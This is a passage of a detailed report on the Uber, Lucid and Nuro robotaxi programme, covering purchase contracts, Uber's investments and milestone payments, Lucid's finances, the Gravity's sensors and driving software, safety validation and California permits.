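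Uber agreed not to sell its Lucid shares for 18 months after the closing, until March 2027. Lucid planned to spend Uber's investment on engineering the robotaxi and on general purposes, so Uber was helping to pay for the development of a car it would later have to buy.

### The promise to buy 20,000 cars

In the release, the companies said only that Uber "aims to deploy" 20,000 or more vehicles, but the contract requires Uber and the fleet partners it chooses to buy at least 20,000 within six years of the start of production. Lucid was then targeting late 2026 for that start. The contract calls the vehicle the Gravity Plus, a Gravity with Nuro's hardware and some changes that Uber requested.

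Uber had to take the first 10,000 vehicles within an initial period, whose length Lucid redacted. It could take the other 10,000 at any time in the six years, and could replace some or all of that second group with another product, whose name Lucid also redacted. That product turned out to be Lucid's midsize model.

Uber's duty to buy depends on Lucid continuing to make the ordinary Gravity, meeting quality thresholds, filling orders on time and building enough cars to satisfy Uber's forecasts. Uber can also reduce its minimum purchase on two other grounds, but Lucid removed both from the public version of the agreement.

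Lucid also withheld the contract's production and delivery schedules. It promised "all commercially reasonable efforts" to meet the dates, which is much weaker than a guarantee. It must tell Uber promptly if it expects to be late, but the passage on the consequences of a delay is blacked out.

Either company can cancel if the other commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, goes bankrupt or stops doing business. The legible text gives neither a right to cancel without cause. However, Lucid may stop making the ordinary Gravity whenever it chooses, and may then stop making the robotaxi version. It would have to give Uber notice and negotiate in good faith about extending production. If Lucid could not extend production and Uber had not yet met its minimum, the minimum would become void.

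The 20,000 figure is therefore more than an aspiration, but far from a firm order. Lucid could not bill Uber for cars left unsold after six years unless it had met its own obligations under the agreement.

### Who answers for what

The contract also divides responsibility when something goes wrong. Lucid buys the parts, including Nuro's sensors and computer, builds the car and certifies that it meets vehicle-safety standards. Lucid also obtains the approvals for a person to drive the car on public roads. Uber or Nuro must obtain the approvals for the car to drive itself, and Nuro alone must show that the self-driving system complies with the rules.

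Lucid provides information for Nuro's safety case, but it does not test or install Nuro's software updates. It only has to give Nuro access to the car's systems so that Nuro can send updates over the air, and it accepts no liability for defects in those updates.

Some problems will arise from the car and the software together, as when Volvo's emergency braking clashed with ATG's system in the Tempe car. The contract calls a problem an "interoperability issue" if it disappears when Nuro's software is removed but the software is not its only cause. Lucid must help find the cause, and the companies responsible share the work of correcting it in proportion to their fault.

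Nuro must carry insurance and protect Lucid against claims arising from Nuro's part of the work. Lucid insures against defects in the car and decides whether to recall it. Uber must make sure that it or its fleet partners insure the cars on the road. Lucid blacked out most of the rules for dividing the cost of an injury claim when the cause is unclear, so the public text doesn't show how much of the risk of a crash Uber has kept.

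Uber and Lucid each appoint two people to a steering committee that meets at least once a month. Nuro has no vote on it, although the programme depends on its software. If the committee and senior executives can't settle a dispute, it goes to binding arbitration in San Francisco.

### April 2026: more cars, fewer Gravitys

On 14 April 2026 Uber and Lucid signed a second production agreement, for at least 25,000 robotaxis based on the Lucid Midsize. Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2026) puts the combined commitment at 35,000 vehicles. The second agreement adds only 15,000 to the original 20,000 because the companies used the clause that let another model replace up to 10,000 Gravitys.

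| | July 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of Gravitys | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Minimum number of Midsize cars | – | 25,000 |
| Total vehicles | 20,000 | 35,000 |
| Uber's total investment in Lucid | $300 million | $500 million |

The total fleet commitment rose by 75%, as Electrek (2026) reported, but Uber's commitment to the Gravity, the only one of the two models then in production, fell by half. This need not reduce early orders, because the 10,000 remaining Gravitys appear to be the ones Uber had to take first.

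Lucid was aiming to start building the Midsize robotaxi in late 2028, and Uber has six years from then to buy its minimum. On that schedule, some of the 35,000 cars might not arrive until late 2034. The conditions resemble those of the first contract, except that they require continued production of the ordinary Midsize instead of the ordinary Gravity. For sales outside the United States, Lucid must also obtain and keep the necessary permits.

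The change makes sense for Uber, which gets a cheaper car for most of its fleet. Khosrowshahi said when announcing it that the Midsize offered "an even clearer path to stronger unit economics", according to Lucid. The change also means Lucid must wait at least two and a half years for its first sales under the larger contract.

Uber's extra $200 million bought 24,038,462 Lucid shares at $8.32 each, and Uber again agreed not to sell shares for 18 months. Lucid intends to use the money to design and develop the Midsize robotaxi. The purchase took Uber's holding to 37,753,583 shares, or 11.5% of Lucid, according to Electrek, which cited Uber's securities filing.

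So far the stake looks like a poor investment. If Uber bought all its shares in these two deals, it paid about $21.87 each for the first batch. At the April price, the whole holding was worth about $314 million, compared with the $500 million Uber had paid. Uber may not mind much if the money gets it a suitable car, but an investor interested only in the shares would have been unlikely to buy more.

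### What "exclusive" covers, and the agreement with Bolt

Riders can book the programme's cars only through Uber's app, but the three companies can also work with other partners.

Lucid still sells ordinary Gravitys to private buyers. In the first contract, it accepted a further restriction for a limited period after production of the robotaxi begins, but it blacked out what it had agreed not to do. Presumably it may not sell a similar Gravity robotaxi to Uber's competitors. The contract also allowed for a restriction on a second product if the companies agreed on one.

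Nuro did not sign the production agreement, so the agreement does not stop it from licensing its system to other carmakers, which is its business. No legible clause stops Uber from getting robotaxis elsewhere, and Uber made its deal with Rivian eight months after the Lucid announcement.

In September 2026 Lucid announced a partnership with Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing company that competes with Uber in Europe. Lambert (2026) reported in *Lucid and Bolt to deploy 25,000 autonomous EVs across Europe* that Bolt aims to put at least 25,000 self-driving Lucids on its network. These cars will share the Midsize platform with Uber's. Bolt intends to own and run them. The companies expect to use Hyperion, Nvidia's ready-made design for a self-driving car's computers and sensors.

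Lucid evidently believes that its promises to Uber allow this. The restriction on the Midsize may not cover Europe, or may not apply until production starts, or Uber may have given its consent. Uber has therefore helped pay for a robotaxi whose platform a competitor will also use. Uber benefits somewhat from this, since a larger production run should make the Midsize cheaper to build and give Lucid more reason to finish it.

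Uber's minimum and Bolt's target add up to 50,000 Midsize robotaxis. Lucid had not yet put the model into production, and about six weeks before the Bolt announcement it had delayed the platform.

### Lucid's sales and losses

Lucid began 2026 planning to build 25,000 to 27,000 cars that year. It repeated the target in April despite a bad first quarter, when a fault in a supplier's second-row seats disrupted Gravity deliveries for 29 days (Lucid, 2026). Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2026) of July gives the second-quarter figures. *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory* (Dnistran, 2026) gives those for the third quarter, and Just Auto gives those for a year earlier.

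| Quarter | Cars built | Cars delivered |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 3,891 | 4,078 |
| January–March 2026 | 5,500 | 3,093 |
| April–June 2026 | 4,774 | 3,953 |
| July–September 2026 | 2,954 | 3,806 |

In the first half of 2026, Lucid built about 3,200 more cars than it delivered. In June it cut one of the two shifts at its Arizona factory and tried to sell its unsold cars. By the end of September it had built 13,228 cars that year. To reach even the low end of its original target, it would have had to build almost 11,800 in the last quarter, four times as many as in the third.

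The seat fault explains part of this, but weak demand explains more, because Lucid was still delivering fewer than 4,000 cars a quarter after it fixed the seats. Lucid also had management problems. Its chief executive, Silvio Napoli, said the company had not known where its own cars were (Dent, 2026, *Lucid CEO says the company didn't know where its own cars were*).

Lucid estimated its first-quarter operating loss at about $1 billion on revenue of just over $280 million, so its costs were about four and a half times its revenue. Third-quarter revenue was $350 million, 12% below analysts' expectations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026), but Lucid (2026) reported that it used 30% less cash that quarter than in the previous one.

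### The Saudi money

Saudi Arabia supports Lucid through Ayar Third Investment Company, an affiliate of its Public Investment Fund. Ayar is Lucid's majority shareholder and its largest source of credit. At the end of March 2026, Lucid reported $3.16 billion in available funds, but only $714 million of that was cash and investments. Almost $2 billion was money it could still borrow from Ayar.

Ayar has repeatedly had to increase its support for Lucid. It enlarged the loan facility from $750 million to about $2 billion in November 2025 and to about $2.5 billion in April 2026, when it also agreed to buy $550 million of preferred shares. In November 2026 the fund added another $1.75 billion in loans. That raised Lucid's available funds to $3.75 billion, which Lucid expects to last into the fourth quarter of 2027, 24/7 Wall St. reported.

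Uber's $500 million is small compared with these sums. Uber also has a weaker claim on Lucid's assets than Ayar, whose preferred shares rank ahead of Uber's ordinary shares if Lucid closes down, though lenders rank ahead of both. Ayar's shares also earn a 9% annual dividend, which is added to their value.

### If Lucid cannot deliver

Lucid should have enough factory capacity to supply the Gravitys. Spread over six years, 10,000 cars average fewer than 1,700 a year, and Lucid has an idle factory shift. Uber may have to take the cars faster, depending on the undisclosed initial period, but Lucid would probably welcome the orders.

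The greater danger is that too few private customers buy the Gravity. If Lucid dropped the ordinary model, it could also drop the robotaxi, and Uber's remaining commitment would lapse. Uber would not have to pay for undelivered cars, but it would have no claim under the purchase minimum to the thousands of cars in its expansion plans.

If Lucid went bankrupt, Uber could cancel the contract and might lose most of its investment. Bankruptcy would also disrupt the upkeep of cars already carrying passengers, because Uber relies on Lucid for warranty repairs and spare parts under a separate service agreement. Testing could continue for a while, because Lucid had delivered all the test vehicles by February 2026, but those vehicles could not replace a supply of new cars. Kothari reported in November, in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*, that more than 100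 Gravitys had been on the road in San Francisco and Houston.

Nuro would be in a worse position than Uber, which has other robotaxi suppliers. Nuro would have to find another carmaker, fit the hardware to a new model and gather new evidence for the safety case. It would also lose the first large customer for its licensing business, unless Uber agreed to wait or buy the replacement car.

Lucid does not look close to collapse, because the Saudi fund has kept lending to it and has far more to lose than Uber does. Delay is more likely, particularly for the Midsize. Lucid plans to launch the consumer version in the second half of 2027, and its money runs out at about the end of that year. The robotaxi version was due about a year later, even before Lucid delayed the platform. So 25,000 of the 35,000 cars depend on money that Lucid has yet to raise.

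## The Lucid Gravity robotaxi and its testing, to May 2026

The Gravity robotaxi looks much like the SUV Lucid sells to private buyers, with extra hardware on the outside and a modified cabin. Unlike Nuro's R2, it has seats, a steering wheel and pedals, so a safety operator can sit inside and take control while Nuro tests how well the system drives.

### The sensors

The Nuro Driver relies on three main kinds of sensor because each has different weaknesses. Cameras record colour, which the software needs to read traffic lights and lane markings, but glare and darkness can degrade the image, and a single image does not measure distance. Lidar measures distance, and it works at night because it supplies its own light, but heavy rain and fog scatter its pulses. Radar works better in bad weather and can measure how fast an object is approaching, but it usually produces a less detailed image.

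Nuro announced a new set of sensors in June 2025, a month before the robotaxi programme. *Nuro Driver's next-gen sensor architecture revealed* (Awan, 2025) lists four kinds of camera: short-range, long-range, ultra-long-range and one for traffic lights. The ultra-long-range camera covers only 30 degrees, which lets it pick out small objects far ahead on a highway. Nuro also replaced its spinning lidars with solid-state ones, which have fewer moving parts and are easier to manufacture. A microphone detects sirens, and another sensor tracks the car's motion.

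The cameras, lidars and radars together cover every direction, with enough overlap that one failure should not leave any side of the car uncovered. Nuro said the new sensors were much better than the old ones in bad weather and at detecting distant debris, animals and cyclists. Awan gives no detection ranges or error rates to support this.

Range matters because a car carrying passengers should brake gently. A car slowing at 3 metres per second squared, less than half of ATG's threshold for an emergency, needs about 220 feet to stop from 45 mph and 535 feet from 70 mph, plus the distance it travels before the brakes come on.

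Nuro used to mount its sensors on a raised arch. On the Gravity, some sit in a low roof module the companies call the halo. The lower shape reduces drag and blocks less of other drivers' view. The roof also carries an LED display, according to Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads* (2026), presumably to help passengers find the right car.

### From sensor data to steering

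The sensors feed a computer based on Nvidia's Drive AGX Thor, according to Electrek's *Nuro secures California driverless permit for Lucid Gravity Uber robotaxis*. Nvidia designed Thor's processor to run transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. In NVIDIA's *Ready to Roll*, an executive explains that one central computer can handle both the sensor data and the driving decisions. Nuro also trains its software on chips from Nvidia, which is one of its investors.

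The software has to work out where the car is. Nuro's *Autonomous driving for all roads and rides* describes combining a cheap stored map with what the sensors detect at that moment. If a road crew has closed a lane since Nuro made the map, the software should notice and not follow the old layout. This could also make it cheaper to enter a new city, because Nuro would not need such a detailed map to begin with.

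The software then repeats the same cycle as the car moves. Suppose somebody is pushing a bicycle across the road:

1. **Perception:** The software finds the person in the sensor data and follows their position from one reading to the next.
2. **Prediction:** It estimates where they might go, for example that they will keep walking into the car's lane.
3. **Planning:** It chooses a path and speed that leave enough room, in this case by slowing down early.
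4. **Control:** It turns that plan into commands to the steering, brakes and motors.

In the Tempe crash, ATG's software failed at prediction.

Only the last step depends heavily on the make of car. Nuro's head of autonomy, T. Schwarz, told Dickmann (2026) that the connection to a vehicle can be limited to steering, braking and acceleration, plus some status and safety signals. The rest of the software should stay the same. He said Nuro had started from scratch with two new car models and had them driving themselves within the previous year. If he is right, replacing Lucid as carmaker would require less new software than one might expect.

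### How much of the driving is learned

Nuro calls its software an "end-to-end" AI model. Strictly, that means a single neural network that learns from examples to turn sensor data into driving decisions, without engineers writing a separate rule for each situation. Nuro pairs its model with "verifiable safety logic" (quoted in Chowdhry, 2026, *Lucid, Nuro, And Uber Unveil Global Robotaxi, Begin Autonomous Road Testing*). Such logic would typically consist of fixed checks on the model's choices, such as rejecting a path through an occupied space.

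The system is probably less of a single network than the label suggests. Nuro's *Safety* describes a shared model for perception, AI-driven mapping and AI-driven behaviour, and says the company tests modules such as routing and mapping individually. Judging by these accounts, the system probably learns most of its driving and operates within a layer of rules that engineers have added. Nuro has not published the rules or how often they override the model.

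Each approach can fail in a different way. ATG's engineers programmed the car to assume that pedestrians would use crosswalks. A learned model can learn from examples that people cross anywhere, but nobody can confirm that it has by reading its code, so Nuro has to test it. Engineers can inspect fixed checks far more easily, but these help only with dangers that somebody anticipated, and only if the sensors have detected the object.

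### Backup systems

If the power assistance for an ordinary car's brakes fails, the driver can still push the pedal hard enough to slow down. With no person as a backup, a driverless car needs a second automatic way to brake and steer, and a second source of power for both.

Nuro's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), a guide for police and fire crews in Texas, states that its vehicles can continue safely after any single fault. That implies the Gravity has backup brakes and steering, but the guide does not explain how they work or how quickly they take over. The guide does show that the Gravity has two low-voltage batteries, one on each side under the bonnet, in addition to the large battery that drives the motors. That description comes from Lucid's emergency guide to the consumer model, so Lucid did not have to add the second low-voltage battery for the robotaxi.

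After a more serious fault, the car turns on its hazard lights and stops. It does the same if it encounters snow, ice, heavy rain or heavy fog. Once stopped, it disables its motors and locks its brakes. After a crash, it will not try to drive itself again, and Nuro tows it away.

Nuro does not say whether a faulty Gravity pulls over before stopping. On a busy street, a car that stops in its lane may cause a collision or hold up an ambulance. California now requires companies to report cars that get stuck during driverless operation. The California DMV also requires them to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official message.

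### Remote staff

A remote assistant monitors the Gravity when nobody is at the wheel. Police who stop the car can call a hotline to ask whether it is driving itself. The car will not drive on until they tell Nuro's staff that it can leave.

Nuro's staff can also drive the car remotely in some cases, rather than only send it guidance. According to the guide, a specialist may be able to move a stopped car if emergency crews ask, and a remote operator can take control when bad weather has halted one. Remote driving needs a working mobile connection, so it cannot replace the car's own ability to stop.

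Nuro has published no figures for how many cars each assistant monitors or how often the cars need help. Both affect cost, because a robotaxi that needs frequent attention saves less on labour. They also affect safety, because one person watching many cars might be slow to notice a problem, and ATG's experience showed that people are bad at watching machines that rarely go wrong.

### How Nuro decides the system is safe enough

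Road tests alone cannot show that a robotaxi is safer than a human driver. The RAND Corporation estimated, in a report quoted by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, that demonstrating safety in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes billions. A hundred test cars each covering 100 miles a day would take about 27 years to drive 100 million miles. If the software changed during that time, it would also be unclear how much the earlier miles still counted.

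Nuro combines three kinds of test: simulation, closed-course testing and supervised driving on public roads. In simulation, engineers can run a rare event thousands of times with small changes, such as a child running out slightly later, but the results depend on how realistic the simulated sensors and people are. On a closed course, they can stage a dangerous situation with a real car and a dummy, but only a limited number of times. Supervised driving on public roads takes the longest to encounter any particular danger, but it is the best way to find dangers that nobody had planned for.

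Before a launch, Nuro says, its commercial, safety, legal and policy staff set goals, and engineers turn them into measurable requirements. The engineers test individual parts of the software, then the behaviour of the whole system in the conditions where Nuro wants to use it, then the vehicle on public roads. Nuro says the system must pass in "dozens of validation categories" before the company approves it for driverless use.

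Nuro has not published the categories or the scores needed to pass, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding its procedure is or whether a failed test would delay a launch. Commercial staff help set the goals, which is not necessarily a problem, since the service has to be useful as well as safe. But their involvement makes the lack of published passing scores more important, because Nuro's money from Uber depends partly on reaching targets.

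The safety case brings the evidence together. Nuro's *Scaling Safety* (2025) says that all six of the company's safety teams contribute to it, covering subjects from the driving software to the handling of high-voltage batteries. The teams follow a common system for finding and reducing risks, which Nuro modelled on an order of the US Federal Aviation Administration. On paper, Nuro is far better organised than ATG was at the time of the Tempe crash.

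The same article says self-driving vehicles "are only safe enough when everyone in and around them trusts" them. This is an odd test of success, because people can trust an unsafe machine, as the operator in Tempe apparently did. A safety case needs a claim that evidence could disprove, such as a maximum rate of serious crashes. Nuro may well have such a claim in its safety case for the Gravity, but it has not published that document.

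### Supervised tests, September 2025 to April 2026

The programme's first engineering cars, Gravitys fitted with the Nuro Driver for testing, arrived in September 2025. After a period of manual driving, Nuro began letting the cars drive themselves on public roads in December, starting in the Bay Area, with safety operators at the wheel.

In January 2026, at the CES consumer electronics fair in Las Vegas, the companies showed the "production-intent" robotaxi, meaning a car built to the design that Lucid expects to manufacture. They also showed Uber's cabin, which lets passengers control their own heated seats. Lucid planned to start production in Arizona later that year, after final validation. The cars on the road were still engineering prototypes, so the test results apply to the production car only to the extent that its hardware is the same.

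Sources differ on the size of the test fleet. Electrek reported in May that Lucid had delivered 75 engineering vehicles. Nuro (2026) put its fleet at nearly 100 cars on 8 May, which were running in several states. The lower figure may have been out of date.

In April, selected Uber employees began ordering rides in the Gravity through Uber's normal app. The companies wanted to test the car, the driving system and the passenger's experience together, according to a Nuro release quoted in Electrek's *Uber begins early test rides of Lucid Gravity robotaxis equipped with Nuro*. These rides can expose problems that a test route does not, such as a pickup point on the wrong side of a busy road. But employees may be more forgiving than customers, and they had a safety operator in the front to sort out any confusion.

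The test cars may use highways with speed limits of up to 70 mph if they have a safety operator. Nuro restricts the Gravity to surface streets with limits of 45 mph or less when it drives without an operator. Many Uber trips across the Bay Area normally involve a freeway, so they would be slow under that restriction.

### Miles and takeovers

Nuro did not publish how many miles the Gravity had driven itself by May 2026, or how often its operators had taken over. Nuro's *We exist to make autonomy accessible to all* claims more than two million autonomous miles with no at-fault incidents. That mileage covers nine types of vehicle and goes back years, and the claim leaves out any crash that Nuro considers somebody else's fault.

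Companies that test in California have had to report their mileage and their "disengagements", occasions when the safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* compares Nuro with Waymo and with Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company:

| Company and reporting year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
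|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |

Consumer Watchdog presents these figures as a warning about the Uber robotaxi. It was also campaigning against a ballot measure that it said Uber had proposed to limit the company's liability for crashes. The figures almost certainly describe Nuro's other vehicles, because the 2025 reporting year ended on 30 November and the Gravity did not start driving itself on public roads until December.

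They are also a poor way to rank companies. The California DMV says in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that it did not design the reports for comparing companies, and that they leave out commercial operations, simulation and tests in other states. The counts also included precautionary and routine interventions, according to the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules, so a cautious company that tells its operators to take over early will look worse than a careless one.

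Nuro's decline from its own earlier record is harder to dismiss. Its cars went less than a third as far between disengagements in 2025 as in 2024. Nuro may have moved to harder roads or been testing new sensors and software, in which case more takeovers would be normal. But the results don't support the idea that the Nuro Driver was improving steadily just before Nuro put it on the road in the Gravity.

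A directly comparable figure for the Gravity may never appear, because California's new rules replace disengagement reports with other measures. Companies must report miles driven, crashes, hard braking, stuck vehicles and failures of the driving system that require the test driver to step in. These measures should be more useful, because a sudden stop from 40 mph reveals more about a car than an operator's decision to take the wheel near a school.

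### California's ladder of permits

At each level of California's system, a company needs the appropriate DMV permit before it can use a California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) permit to carry passengers. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* sets out the passenger permits.

| Permit | Agency | What it allows | Status for the Gravity, end of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
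| Testing with a driver | DMV | Tests on any public road in the state, with a safety operator | Held |
| Drivered pilot | CPUC | Passengers in supervised test cars, without fares | Issued 7 May |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Tests without a safety operator, within an approved area and conditions | Received in April |
| Driverless pilot | CPUC | Passengers in driverless test cars, without fares | Not held |
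| Deployment | DMV | Commercial use | Not held |
| Drivered deployment | CPUC | Paid rides with a safety operator | Not held |
| Driverless deployment | CPUC | Paid rides without a safety operator | Not held |

In the autumn of 2026, California DMV (2026) listed 26 companies with permits to test with a driver, six with permits to test without one, and four with deployment permits. Nuro held one of the four deployment permits, but it evidently covers delivery vehicles, since its top speed of 25 to 35 mph is the same as in Nuro's earlier testing permit for the R2. Electrek reported in May that Nuro still needed a deployment permit for the robotaxi service.

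Nuro says it received the driverless testing permit in April, although Engadget and Electrek covered it in May. The DMV's list does not give issue dates, so it cannot confirm the month, but nothing in the state's records contradicts Nuro. Nuro received the CPUC permit in May and announced it the next day.

The driverless testing permit greatly extended what Nuro was already allowed to do. *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (California DMV, 2025) lists two models of delivery robot as Nuro's driverless vehicles, the R2 in ten towns and the R3 in four of those or neighbouring towns. The new permit added the Gravity and covered all of Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, day and night, at up to 45 mph. San Francisco lies outside both counties, so Uber's employees were taking supervised rides in a city where Nuro could not yet remove the operator.

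The California Public Utilities Commission issued the drivered pilot permit on 7 May 2026, about four weeks after Nuro applied. The commission's *Class P Charter-Party Permit* (2026) requires a DMV-licensed test operator to drive or operate the car whenever it carries passengers. It forbids fares and excludes airports unless the airport agrees. Nuro (2026) had told the agency in a sworn letter that it planned to use Priuses as well as Gravitys and that a trained safety driver would supervise every passenger trip.

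Uber's employees had begun their rides before the CPUC issued this permit, which was presumably allowed because they were not ordinary customers. *CPUC Approves New Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Service Under Pilot Program* describes the agency's permits as a requirement for companies that carry members of the public.

In early May 2026, the companies still planned to open the Bay Area service by the end of the year. Nuro had not started driverless tests of the Gravity. According to Electrek, Nuro had not applied for the DMV deployment permit or for the CPUC's permission to run a driverless ride-hailing service. It had less than eight months to finish the tests and obtain both.

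## The $500 million for Nuro, June 2026

Some of Uber's money for Nuro depends on driverless tests of the Gravity. The sources for Roy's report of 3 June described three sums, which together come to nearly $500 million:

- Uber's part of the $203 million funding round that Nuro closed in August 2025
- a follow-on investment that neither company had announced, "significantly larger" than Uber's first
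- milestone payments, tied to development and commercial targets

Roy gave no amount for any of the three, but Uber's part of the round must have been less than the $97 million that Nuro raised in August 2025. Nuro did not list Uber among the April investors, and SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, Uber join $97M investment in autonomous driving startup Nuro* (2025) lists it among the August investors, with Nvidia, the investment firm Baillie Gifford and others. So about four-fifths or more of Uber's commitment was outside the round.

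The three sums may overlap. In August 2025 Nuro described Uber's whole investment as "conditioned on achieving a schedule of development and commercial milestones", and said the round included part of that investment. Some of the money Uber had already paid by June 2026 may therefore also have depended on milestones.

Uber may have planned most of the $500 million from the start, so the total doesn't necessarily mean that it had increased its planned investment. In July 2025, Nuro's co-founder Dave Ferguson said Uber would invest "significantly more" in Nuro than the $300 million it was then putting into Lucid, according to *Uber to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in Lucid and Nuro*.

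### How the figure changed in retelling

The split of Uber's $500 million between the funding round, the follow-on investment and the milestone payments is not public. Rallies' *Uber Commits Nearly $500M to Nuro with Milestones for Driverless Testing* wrongly treats the entire $203 million round as Uber's money and the remaining $297 million as milestone payments. Nvidia, T. Rowe Price and other investors also paid into the round, and the calculation omits the follow-on investment.

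The Next Web's *Uber's bet on Nuro is bigger than it let on* (2026) wrongly describes the commitment as half a billion dollars "with more contingent on milestones". Roy's total already includes the milestone payments.

Other accounts described the commitment as a completed payment. Jalopnik's *Uber Drops $500 Million On Autonomy Startup* (2026) says Uber reportedly spent the money, and Carscoops' *Uber Paused Self-Driving After A Fatal Crash* (2026) describes Uber as "pouring" the full sum into Nuro. Two weeks later, a TTNews article on the Houston plan said only that Uber had invested "hundreds of millions of dollars" in Lucid and Nuro, which is vaguer but does not suggest a single payment of $500 million.

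### What Uber's accounts show

Unlike Lucid, Nuro is a private company and does not have to report Uber's investment. Uber publishes accounts but does not mention Nuro in the notes for January to March 2026 (Uber, 2026). It lists its stake in the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi separately and groups its other private holdings under "Other", which grew from $1,455 million to $1,800 million over those three months.

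Uber spent $332 million on shares in private companies during the quarter, up from $179 million a year earlier. The follow-on investment in Nuro could be part of that. If Uber made the whole investment that quarter by buying shares, it was at most $332 million. But Uber may have paid some or all of it earlier or later.

Some of the money may not have bought shares immediately. Uber also reported holding convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares in the borrower under agreed conditions. It did not name the borrowers, and the footnotes to its accounts do not link these loans to Nuro.

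The investment is probably too small for Uber to have to list separately. In the same quarter, Uber spent $3 billion buying back its own shares, six times its commitment to Nuro.

### The milestones

One of Roy's two sources described the targets and their dates:

| Target | Date given in June 2026 | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First few milestones, not named | Already met, on time | Uber had released some money |
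| Testing without a driver | Later in 2026 | Still to come |
| Carrying passengers in driverless cars | By the end of 2026 | Still to come |
| Expanding the service | 2027 | Still to come |

The companies announced the first driverless tests on 24 November. Quartz puts the expansion in 2026, but Roy's source expected it the following year. *Uber reportedly commits $500m to robotaxi startup Nuro* (Vimal, 2026) gives the correct date.

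The descriptions of the targets omit the details that would matter most in a dispute. "Testing without a driver" could mean one car on a quiet street at night or fifty cars in daytime traffic. The passengers could be Uber employees or members of the public. Expansion could mean more cars in the Bay Area, a launch in Houston, or both. The contract presumably defines these terms, but neither company has published the definitions or how much Uber pays when each target is met.

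### Why investors pay in stages

Paying in stages limits what an investor loses if a project fails early. Suppose an investor plans to put $400 million into a company that has an even chance of failing its first big test. Paying $100 million at the start and the other $300 million only after the company passes would cut the loss from a failed test from $400 million to $100 million. The average outlay would fall from $400 million to $250 million, and the investor would still own its full stake if the company succeeded.

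The arrangement also helps Uber, which knows far less than Nuro about how often Nuro's software makes mistakes. Uber can learn little about this from supervised demonstrations. Nuro takes a much bigger risk when it sends out a car with nobody at the wheel, so its willingness to do so is some evidence of how reliable its engineers believe the software is.

On Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), its chief financial officer, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said its investments in self-driving software companies were typically equity investments "with clear milestones". He said they gave Uber a view of its partners' plans and priority when those partners began commercial service. Uber also got a seat on Nuro's board as part of the 2025 deal, so it should hear about delays before an ordinary customer would.

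Uber is only partly protected. The terms Roy reported don't include a refund if Nuro fails after receiving money, and Uber's threat to withhold the rest becomes less believable as a launch approaches. If Nuro missed a target and ran short of cash, Uber could refuse to pay and risk losing the driving system for its Lucid cars, or it could pay anyway. Many investors in that position would extend the deadline.

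Nuro carries the opposite risk. Staged financing stops the funding when a company misses a technical target, which is usually when the company needs more money to fix the problem.

### What a dated target can do to a safety decision

Subject to its permits, Nuro decides when the Gravity is ready to drive without an operator, and it receives money when the car starts doing so. If a test in late November showed the cars braking too late for cyclists at dusk, and the fix took six weeks, waiting for it would push the first driverless rides, and the payment tied to them, into January.

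A six-week delay would cost Nuro little if the contract merely postponed the payment, but it could cost tens of millions of dollars if the payment lapsed at the end of the year. The prospect of losing that money might make managers readier to believe that the fault was rare, or that a temporary speed limit would deal with it, even if nobody falsified a test.

It is unclear whether Nuro has a contractual deadline. Roy's source described the dates as plans and expectations, but Nuro's own reference to a "schedule" of milestones suggests that the contract contains dates.

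Uber's public priorities are mostly commercial. On Uber's August call, an analyst asked Khosrowshahi which signs of progress he would watch over the next 12 months. He said the most important were "launches and the number of cities that we are live in", and also mentioned service quality and utilisation (the number of paid trips each car makes per day). He did not give a measure of safety, but the question was about strategy, not Nuro's contract, and later in the call he raised problems that self-driving cars had had around school buses and emergency vehicles.

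However, a serious crash could cost both companies far more than a missed payment, as Uber found when the Tempe crash stopped its testing for nine months. California's regulators can also refuse a permit even if Nuro urgently needs the money. Nuro was probably not desperate for cash in 2026, since it had expected the money it raised in April 2025, before Uber invested, to last into 2027.

No public evidence shows that the payments changed a safety decision at Nuro. Nuro met the early milestones on time, which could reflect haste but could equally reflect sound engineering and realistic targets. In November the companies delayed the Bay Area launch from 2026 to early 2027, so they evidently did not put the planned date above everything else, although the permits alone could explain the delay. Outsiders would have trouble detecting pressure from the payments because they cannot see the contract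 or the test scores that Nuro requires.

Contract terms can reduce the problem. For example, Uber could pay when an independent assessor accepts the safety case, or pay in full for a milestone even if Nuro reaches it late. Neither company has said whether the agreement includes terms like these.

### Two rough sums

Spread over the 35,000 Lucid cars, $500 million comes to about $14,300 a car. That falls within the $10,000 to $15,000 that Chapin's remarks implied for the cost of Nuro's system, but only by coincidence. As far as anyone has reported, Uber's money is an investment in Nuro and does not pay for the equipment in the cars. Somebody still has to buy each car's sensors and computer, and Nuro will presumably charge for its software as well.

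The number of cars is also uncertain. If Uber took only the 10,000 Gravitys and the Midsize never arrived, the figure would be $50,000 a car. If Uber later sold its Nuro shares for what it paid, it would have lost little except the use of the money in the meantime. The per-car figure gives a sense of the investment's scale but doesn't measure what a robotaxi costs.

At Nuro's $6 billion valuation, $500 million would buy Uber about 8% of the company. The American Bazaar calls that valuation "post-money", meaning it already includes the cash from the 2025 round. Of Uber's money, only the $97 million it put into that round definitely bought shares at that price, and it would have bought 1.6% of Nuro.

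The rest depends on the price of the later shares. Suppose, for simplicity, that Uber put $100 million into the round and then $400 million into newly issued shares:

| Nuro's value just before the $400 million | Uber's resulting stake |
|---|---|
| $3 billion | About 13% |
| $6 billion | About 8% |
| $12 billion | About 5% |

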